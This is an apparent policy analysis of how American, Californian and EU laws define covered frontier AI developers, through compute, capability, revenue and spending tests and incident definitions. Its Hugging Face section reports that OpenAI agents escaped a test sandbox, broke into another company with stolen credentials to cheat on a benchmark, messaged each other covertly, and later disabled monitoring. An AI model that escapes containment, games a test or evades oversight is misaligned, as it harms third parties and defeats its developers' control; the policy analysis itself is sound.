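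The sponsors compare the bill's penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors have a quantity to look for, because the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. The bill's capability tests have no such unit. That is a legal weakness as well as a practical one, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, says the prison terms apply to people who violate the law recklessly. That standard may protect developers who made a reasonable mistake about a model's abilities, but it would also give them a defence whenever the evidence was unclear.

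The bill is written to ban an ability, but its requirements before training depend on a compute threshold, which a developer can check in advance. According to Stan, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

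The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January if it hasn't passed by then.

A vague definition is safer in a law that tells officials to study a danger than in one that prosecutors enforce, because prosecutors need to know exactly where the danger begins. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, uses a vague definition for study. According to a paraphrase on Congress Docket, an unofficial site, the bill describes artificial superintelligence in terms of long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains and potential self-modification to escape human control. In the copy on Congress.wiki, the bill directs a federal testing programme to consider how to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise,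 with options that include nationalization.

### Recursive self-improvement

Several politicians would regulate the process that might produce superintelligence. Casar said that his bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Crowell & Moring describe three further proposals:

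- Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems themselves design more capable ones.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until a set of federal safeguards is in place.
- Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to report "unsafe" cases promptly.

Small differences in wording would change who is covered. Suppose a model proposes experiments, writes the code and chooses the best result, and an engineer then approves the final training run. A definition that applies only when there is no human input would miss this, and a company could keep one engineer approving runs just to avoid being covered. Without that condition, the definition could cover a model that suggests a single improvement to its successor's training code. Khanna's wording refers to what a model can do, so a developer might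 break the law without using the model for research. Cantwell's wording depends on someone deciding which cases are unsafe, and the developer would see those cases first.

A law could instead be based on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and with AI assistance they cut it to a ninth. They would be making two years' progress in one, so a law with a threshold of double speed would apply. But the calculation requires knowing how fast the researchers would have worked that year without AI. A laboratory that uses AI in every project has no work done without it for comparison, and outsiders would have even less information.

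### A definition kept by a federal agency

If abilities and tests change this quickly, legislators may do better to leave them out of the statute. In an article published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to write a definition in consultation with the private sector, base it on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. She argues that compute thresholds can subject models with identical capabilities to different rules, and that state and foreign definitions may diverge further unless Congress acts.

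An agency could deal with obsolete benchmarks by replacing them within months. But Maldonado doesn't name any capability, score or testing method, so the agency would face every difficulty described above. Assigning the task to an expert body doesn't fix what Bommasani and colleagues call "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

The more basic objection is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. Developers can use smaller models to predict a large model's average error fairly well, but its specific abilities are harder to forecast. A capability definition therefore does poorly on the first criterion SB 53 lists for officials to consider, which is whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it.

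How much this matters depends on the duty. A transparency report is due at release, and a developer can finish its tests by then. A duty to protect the model from theft needs to apply during training, because a thief could take a nearly finished copy. Rules on internal use need to apply as soon as training ends, since employees may start using the model that day. Compute remains the obvious trigger for duties that begin before release.

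### Compute first, then tests

A layered law would use a compute threshold as a first filter, an approach that Heim and Koessler defend. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify a regulator and have the model tested. The test results would determine whether the developer had heavier duties, such as adopting a safety framework and undergoing an audit. Large developers already test their models against capability thresholds that they write themselves, but under a layered law someone else would set the capability threshold.

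Suppose developers train 40 models above the compute threshold in a year, and five of them are dangerous. If the tests identify four of the five and wrongly flag four harmless models, eight models get the heavier duties. A law based on compute alone would impose those duties on all 40. The layered design spares 31 harmless models but misses one dangerous one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the duties are and how much they reduce the danger. The law would still need a designation power like the Commission's for dangerous models below the compute threshold.

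If the heavier duties start only after a test finds a dangerous ability, a developer gains by testing late or badly. The EU avoids this by applying its duties above 10^25 operations unless the developer successfully argues that its model should be exempt. But harmless models then carry the full burden until they are exempted, and a shortage of qualified testers would lengthen the wait. A compromise is to apply security and notification duties at the compute threshold, and to treat a missing or inadequate test as if it had found a dangerous ability. Developers would then have a reason to test promptly, and a company with a harmless model could drop the heavier duties once it had proper results.

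The law would also have to require new tests when a developer adds powerful tools or further training, since either can change the result. Frequent retesting would burden companies that update their models every few weeks, so the drafters would need to say how large a change requires a new test. For an open model, the requirement would cover only the original developer's updates, because other people can modify their copies without telling anyone.

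## Tests of company size: revenue, spending and affiliates

Training compute and test scores describe a model. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act also use measures of company size, and reserve their heavier duties for developers above a threshold. This spares small companies the cost of frameworks and audits, and gives officials fewer companies to supervise.

The size threshold is partly a political compromise. Shortly before passing SB 53, California legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

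Under all these texts, a developer's size matters only after the developer has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Developers below the size threshold can therefore be exempt from the heavier duties, but a company that doesn't meet the compute threshold isn't brought under those duties because of its size.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers, whatever the properties of their models. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no compute threshold.

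They argue that some serious risks don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model. Or it might have one model that can act autonomously but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that has it. The two together could be dangerous, yet a law aimed at models trained with more than 10^26 operations might not cover the weaker one.

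Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models and the systems around them.

Regulating the company also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer that updates its model every week must decide which updates qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and disclose major decisions that might add such capabilities.

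These are good arguments for company-wide duties, but a law could impose those duties without a company-wide trigger, by applying them to any developer that has trained one model above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 comes close to it, because the framework it requires covers governance, security and internal use.

Proponents argue that a spending trigger would need updating less often than a compute threshold and would be easier for non-specialist legislators to follow. But spending is also hard to measure. The sample text counts only research aimed at broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could dispute what its research was for. Also, only the company knows how much it plans to spend.

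### Small companies with influential models

The expert group that advised Governor Newsom in 2025 warned against generic tests of company size. It gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by conventional measures such as the number of employees, and that a size test may cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

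A test of AI spending largely solves the last two problems, because leading developers spend billions on AI research and a retailer trying out chatbots does not. But it doesn't solve the problem of small developers. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would have cost about $5.3 million. The company also paid for staff and earlier experiments, but its total costs could still have been far below $1 billion.

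Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, and admit they have no very good answer for other developers. This is a reasonable defence of regulating large companies, but it doesn't justify exempting a small company that has a dangerous model. A law could cover any developer that spends $1 billion a year or has a model with a proven dangerous ability.

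### How the tests differ

The main American texts and proposals measure size in four ways:

- SB 53, which New York and Illinois have since copied, requires gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates.
- The original RAISE Act required more than $100 million of compute costs in total for training frontier models.
- The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including affiliates. It has a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion.
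- Anthropic (2026) proposes either more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion a year of AI research spending. Its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, as in Europe.

If a size test requires a developer to exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, the developer can escape it by staying below either one. It would have to stay below both if exceeding one were enough. The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires both, so a laboratory could spend billions and avoid the tier by selling almost nothing. It would then need no framework or audit and would not have to report risks from internal use, even though it may use its models only internally.

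Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it targets a "handful of companies" and not startups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The $1 billion spending test already excludes nearly all startups, so the revenue test mainly helps well-funded laboratories with few customers.

An "or" test can instead cover too much. Anthropic's version would include a company that earns $600 million from AI but does little research, if it has trained a model above 10^25 operations. Anthropic has made this less likely by raising its revenue figure. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes its earlier proposal of about $100 million of revenue or about $1 billion of research or capital spending.

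#### The period

The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds cover three years, so they are lower than they seem next to annual thresholds. Per year, its revenue threshold is less than $17 million, and its spending threshold is about a third of Anthropic's.

SB 53 measures revenue by calendar year, which is simple but can lag far behind a company's growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion about five months later, according to *31 June 2026* (Evans, 2026). A smaller laboratory that earned $450 million in 2026 and five times as much in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028.

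The FRONTIER Act would apply its size test on the first day of each month, so it would catch such growth sooner. Starting a year after enactment, a newly qualifying developer would have 90 days to publish its framework. The longer window also makes it pointless to delay a few December sales until January. But a developer that shrinks could remain in the large tier for up to three years, and one near the threshold would have to total its affiliates' revenue and AI spending every month.

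#### What counts as revenue

SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". Evans notes that Anthropic reports revenue before deducting payments to the partners that run its models for customers, while OpenAI reports it after deducting them. Both companies are far above the $500 million threshold, but the method could determine whether a smaller company exceeds it. If a laboratory sells $600 million of access through cloud companies that keep a fifth, its revenue is $600 million by Anthropic's method and $480 million by OpenAI's. The word "gross" favours the higher figure, but accounting rules may require the laboratory to record only its share if the cloud company controls the service before the customer receives it.

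Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales wouldn't count. This makes the test more relevant but easier to manipulate. A software company could include an AI assistant in its ordinary subscription at no extra charge and claim that the assistant earns nothing. The framework would also adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, which SB 53 does not do. At 3% inflation, SB 53's threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

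#### What counts as spending

If a developer buys $900 million of chips, it might record the cost in its accounts as $180 million a year for five years. The U.S. House bill counts spending when the developer pays or incurs it, however the accounts treat it. But it counts only the part "attributable" to AI development, training, modification, security or evaluation. If the developer uses the chips 60% of the time for development and 40% to serve customers, $540 million probably counts. The developer calculates this split itself, and it could claim a lower share for development.

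A test based on compute cost must specify how to price the compute, because a developer that owns its chips pays no rent and one that receives cloud credits from an investor may pay no cash. The original RAISE Act therefore valued compute at average published cloud prices when training began, much as SB 1047 did. This method treats owners and renters alike. At the market price of $2 an hour used earlier, 10^26 operations cost $139 million. An owner that could use its own cost of $1.20 an hour would report only $83 million.

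New York's original company test excluded very few developers. A model that wasn't distilled from another had to cost more than $100 million in compute to count as a frontier model, so training one was usually enough to make a company a large developer. The test mattered mainly for companies that distilled other developers' models.

### Four invented developers

Suppose each of these developers has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, worth $278 million at $2 an hour:

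- A research laboratory has no revenue. It has spent $3 billion on AI development over two years, half of it in the past year.
- A software company earned $600 million from AI last year and has spent $700 million on AI development over three years.
- A retailer's AI subsidiary has no revenue and has spent $400 million over three years. The retail group earns $20 billion a year from its shops and has spent another $800 million on other AI projects over the same period, such as warehouse robots.
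- A start-up with no previous revenue has spent $400 million. It sells its model and all rights to it for $2 billion to an insurer that earns $10 billion a year and has never trained a frontier model.

"Light duties" in the table means those that apply to every frontier developer, such as publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents.

| Developer | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
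|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | Light duties: no revenue | Covered: compute cost above $100 million | Light duties: fails the revenue test | Covered: spent more than $1 billion last year |
| Software company | Heavier duties: revenue above $500 million | Covered: compute cost above $100 million | Light duties: spent less than $1 billion | Covered: AI revenue above $500 million |
| Retailer's subsidiary | Heavier duties: the group's revenue counts | Covered: compute cost above $100 million | Heavier duties if the rest of the group counts as affiliates | Not covered: AI revenue and yearly spending both too low |
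| Start-up that sells its model | Start-up: light duties at first. Insurer: none | Start-up until the sale, then the insurer | Start-up: light duties, because it spent less than $1 billion. Insurer: none | Start-up: only if the sale price counts as AI revenue. Insurer: no |

The research laboratory spends the most on AI, yet it has only light duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Of the four, Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger would cover only the laboratory. The subsidiary could face heavier duties under the FRONTIER Act, partly because the bill counts spending on any kind of AI, including the warehouse robots.

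The sale exposes a gap in the other tests. In California, the start-up is the frontier developer because it trained the model. JD Supra's *California SB 53* interprets the law as keeping a developer responsible for a model even if the developer later uses less compute than the threshold, but this doesn't settle what happens after a sale. Selling the model appears to count as deploying it, so the start-up would have to publish a transparency report. The insurer could then release the model to the public without publishing anything, at least if it did no further training.

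If the $2 billion counts as revenue, the start-up would also become a large frontier developer the following January, when it might have no frontier model left. The original RAISE Act avoided this by treating a buyer as the developer if it acquired all the intellectual property rights, but that clause could be inapplicable if the seller kept even a minor right. The result in California might differ if the insurer bought the whole start-up, because the insurer's revenue would then count under the affiliate rule.

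### Laboratories with money but few sales

None of these tests counts money raised from investors. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). It is no longer a good example of a small company, but the funding doesn't show how much it earns or spends. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it could meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test by spending about a seventh of the new money on AI development, but it would still need $50 million of revenue.

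Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that funded DeepSeek's early work. If he controls both, High-Flyer's revenue would count towards SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Someone would then have to decide whether a fund's revenue includes its trading profits or only its fees.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is closer to the invented research laboratory. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and it said it would not sell a product until it had built superintelligence. The company has not disclosed its training compute. If it trained a frontier model before it had customers, it would have only light duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would cover it in any year when it spent more than $1 billion on research.

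### Whose accounts to combine

Without an affiliate rule, a developer could put its researchers in one company and its sales in another, and both might fall below the size test. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) combines the revenue of companies linked by direct or indirect control. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so it may leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

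Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to disregard artificial splits, as they sometimes do in bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. SB 1047 would also have let courts disregard some corporate structures that developers had set up to limit their liability.

SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Two subsidiaries could take turns training one model past 10^26 operations, and each could claim to have used too little compute to be a frontier developer. Unrelated companies that build on open models could do the same. A law could prevent this among affiliates by adding together the compute they use on the same model.

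Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines control, which matters for joint ventures. Suppose two companies, each with $5 billion of revenue, each own half of a laboratory with no revenue. If control requires a majority of the votes, neither owner is an affiliate and the laboratory has only light duties in California. American banking law treats ownership of 25% of a bank's voting shares as control, and a similar rule would make both owners affiliates. But it would also count a venture fund with a 25% stake and the other companies that the fund controls, so a start-up could become "large" because its investor also owns a supermarket chain.

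A parent company could spin off its laboratory by giving the laboratory's shares to its own shareholders. If no shareholder controls both companies, they stop being affiliates. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the parent's revenue from the previous year still counts toward the laboratory's total. If it doesn't, the laboratory could lose its heavier duties on the day of the split. If the parent had trained the model and then transferred it, the new company might not even be a frontier developer. Legislators could count a predecessor's revenue, spending and training for a few years after a split, but a truly independent laboratory would then have duties based on money it no longer had.

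A customer may also pay for the training. Suppose a carmaker with no researchers pays a laboratory $1.5 billion to build a model on computers that the carmaker rents. The laboratory may have spent little on compute. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which could cover the carmaker, although it could argue that it only placed an order.

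A law could treat both companies as developers unless their contract makes one of them responsible for the duties. The companies would then have a reason to choose whichever has lighter duties, so the law would need to apply the size test to their combined accounts. It would also need to exclude customers who only pay for access to a finished model, or every large buyer of AI could count as a developer.

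## Wording that narrows the duty after a company is covered

A company covered by SB 53 may still have little to do. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, plan only for catastrophic risks, and report only critical incidents. The law defines "deploy," "catastrophic" and "critical" narrowly, and it lets the company write its own safety plan.

### Releasing a model and using it in-house

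Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling online access counts, even to one outside customer, and so does publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. But access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model doesn't count. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has the same definition and exception.

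The exception lets outside specialists test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities before its developer has published a report on it. But it may also cover a commercial preview. A developer could give 40 paying companies early access for three months, collect their comments and call it an evaluation. If the companies used the model for their ordinary work, the main purpose would look commercial, but neither text explains how to decide what the main purpose is. Legislators could treat access as deployment once a recipient pays for it or uses the results in its own business. Developers would then have to publish before many genuine trials, since testers often find faults while using a model for ordinary work.

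The FRONTIER Act requires a new report when a model is substantially modified. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the model "is deployed", such as a new feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition might not cover a month of extra training in biology, which could make a model more dangerous without changing how customers access it. The bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could close this gap.

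Employees aren't third parties, so a developer can use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. Every frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents during that period, but SB 53's rules on assessing and disclosing the risks of internal use apply only to large frontier developers. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, these large developers' frameworks must cover the risks of internal use and describe how they review those risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". If 30 engineers run thousands of copies of a model day and night, a company could argue that the use isn't extensive because only 30 people are involved, and a regulator could argue that it is because of the number of copies. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by omitting the word.

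California requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. Without that requirement, a developer that chose to report yearly could use a model internally and retire it before sending the state any summary of its risks.

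SB 53 doesn't settle whether an affiliate is a third party. It adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's for the size test, so a company could argue that the whole group is one enterprise and that sharing a model within the group isn't deployment. On that reading, a group with 100,000 employees could give all of them its laboratory's new model without publishing a transparency report.

Most duties in the EU AI Act start when a company places a model on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants would probably fall outside this exclusion, while one that used it only for research into its next model would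 be much more likely to qualify.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess risks from its development as well as its use, and the duty to notify the European Commission can begin before training ends. The Act therefore covers some of the period before release if the company intends to sell the model. Its coverage is weakest for a model that a company builds only for its own researchers and never sells.

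### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a framework must address. Its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage apply to a single incident. If criminals used a model to carry out 2,000 extortion attacks that cost $1 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. The law doesn't specify how to count incidents, so a prosecutor could call the campaign one incident, particularly if every attack used the same flaw in the same software.

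The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither phrase has a numerical threshold. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill a million people. That is an expected loss of 100 lives, yet the developer could still call the risk immaterial because the chance is small. A fixed probability threshold would make the wording more precise, but nobody can estimate such chances well enough to apply it, and a developer could choose assumptions that kept its estimate below the threshold.

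The duty covers only certain kinds of conduct. California's law includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but its weapons clause covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage and still fit neither description. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which would cover much of the gang's conduct.

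Both texts exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, and because the source can't be a foundation model, companies can't excuse their models by pointing to each other's. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that gathers steps from 30 published papers, corrects the mistakes and puts the steps in order. Each fact is public but the working procedure isn't, so a developer could defend leaving this risk out of its framework by reading "information" as the separate facts. Legislators could rule out that reading by stating that selection, correction and troubleshooting count as new assistance.

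The same figures became controversial in October 2026, after the press obtained Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act. According to Mother Jones, citing Politico, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The magazine objected that officials couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

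Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and wouldn't absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. He conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply in his newsletter *thezvi*, argues that critics were right about the figures all along and that an attack by OpenAI's models that summer had shown how little the figures cover.

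Cimino is right about where the numbers came from, but California's SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a company must plan for and disclose. Many precautions against a disaster also reduce smaller harms, so a high figure may be tolerable there. It may be far too high in Anthropic's draft, where the numbers determine whether officials can stop a model at all and the added word "imminent" makes the test harder to meet. Lowering the figure for both purposes would require companies to plan for many ordinary accidents, so a law could set a lower figure for emergency powers alone.

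Mowshowitz also complains that the attack would not have triggered anything under these thresholds, even though any reasonable person would want a report of it. The draft may still require one, since Cimino says it separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

### The Hugging Face test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks because they were supposed to be in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents, copies of the models working on their own, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials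 and a previously unknown software flaw. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test.

California's legislators had anticipated something like this, since their findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and "loss of control" among the dangers (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But the definition of a critical safety incident covers four categories, each with a further condition. The table assumes that at least one of the models exceeded 10^26 operations, which seems likely.

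| Kind of incident | Further condition in SB 53 | Did the attack qualify in California? | Further condition in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No | None |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | The harm must reach the catastrophic scale | No | Same |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No | None |
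| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit this, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Same |

Nobody has reported an injury from the attack, so it does not meet California's first or third condition. It does not meet the second either, because there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

The part about deception doesn't require an injury, so it gives California its only real argument. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. An official could call this a deceptive way around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone at the company, and that they deceived only Hugging Face, by using stolen credentials.

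OpenAI could also claim the exception for tests designed to elicit such behaviour. That claim looks weaker, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not an escape from it. OpenAI would also struggle to deny that the episode showed increased risk, because it called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". A cautious company would have filed a report, but a court could reasonably decide that the law didn't require one.

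A later disclosure fits this part of the provision better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents interfered with the developer's own oversight, but a regulator would still have to show that this involved deception and materially increased catastrophic risk.

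The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, because its loss-of-control clause doesn't require an injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, however, so a company could dispute the term. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to it in this case, arguing that people were confusing autonomy with a badly specified reward on a task the AI had been told to do. A developer could make the same argument, that its agents were only pursuing the high score it had asked for. But OpenAI did lose control in the ordinary sense, because it meant to confine its agents to the sandbox and failed.

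New York's original RAISE Act instead covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI had asked only for a high score, so the attack on another company seems to fit.

#### What OpenAI reported

According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced this publicly the next day. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. OpenAI's announcement came within both deadlines, but a public announcement isn't a filing with a regulator, and the company chose what to include.

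It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI also reported the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the company could have filed one without it becoming public. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

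The state used other powers to find out more. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a subpoena that Attorney General Rob Bonta served around the start of October. On 16 November he sued the company. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of others. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

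Such claims don't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, but they come months after the event. A reporting duty is meant to alert officials while they can still warn other companies.

#### How wide to make the definition

If SB 53 dropped its injury condition without defining loss of control, developers might have to report trivial incidents. Agents often do small things their users didn't want, such as deleting the wrong file. If a developer ran 50 million sessions a week and one in 100,000 involved such a mistake, the developer might file 500 reports a week, and officials could miss a serious one.

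Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as Anthropic's draft apparently does. Investigators can check whether that happened without debating what control means. The rule would need a second clause to cover agents that disable monitoring within their developer's own network.

California's government has since recommended expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline would do little by itself, because OpenAI would argue that the law required no report of the July attack.

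### Plans that companies write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, but sets no minimum for any of them. One company could promise extra safeguards once a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a weapon, while another could promise them only once the model can guide the novice through the whole process. Both would satisfy the law, and the second company would be less likely to break its promise.

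In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first release that OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for models at that level, meaning safeguards against a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work, as opposed to a person misusing it. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them.

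OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It read the wording as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests, which measured autonomy indirectly, had not found long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to have become public.

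The dispute shows how a company can reinterpret a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI knew what it had meant by the phrase, but outsiders had only the published text. That history may support OpenAI's reading, but a framework has little value to the public if its author can supply a missing condition after a release. SB 53 also exempts statements about compliance that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so even a mistaken claim to have followed the framework might not break the rule against misleading statements.

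A company can also change its framework before it tells the public. According to Mondaq, a developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the change on 31 March. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would prevent this, but it would also delay urgent improvements unless the law exempted changes that only tightened safeguards.

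Courts have long read ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them. A frontier AI law could apply the same rule to companies' frameworks. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, but also to promise less.

### Who should set the baseline

California's government proposed a more direct solution in November 2026. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for every AI company. It also recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous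 AI models*). The recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature enacts them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still write their own frameworks, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. For the very largest developers, outside verifiers would assess whether the framework was adequate as well as whether the company followed it. The adequacy check matters because a company that promises almost nothing can pass an audit that checks only compliance.

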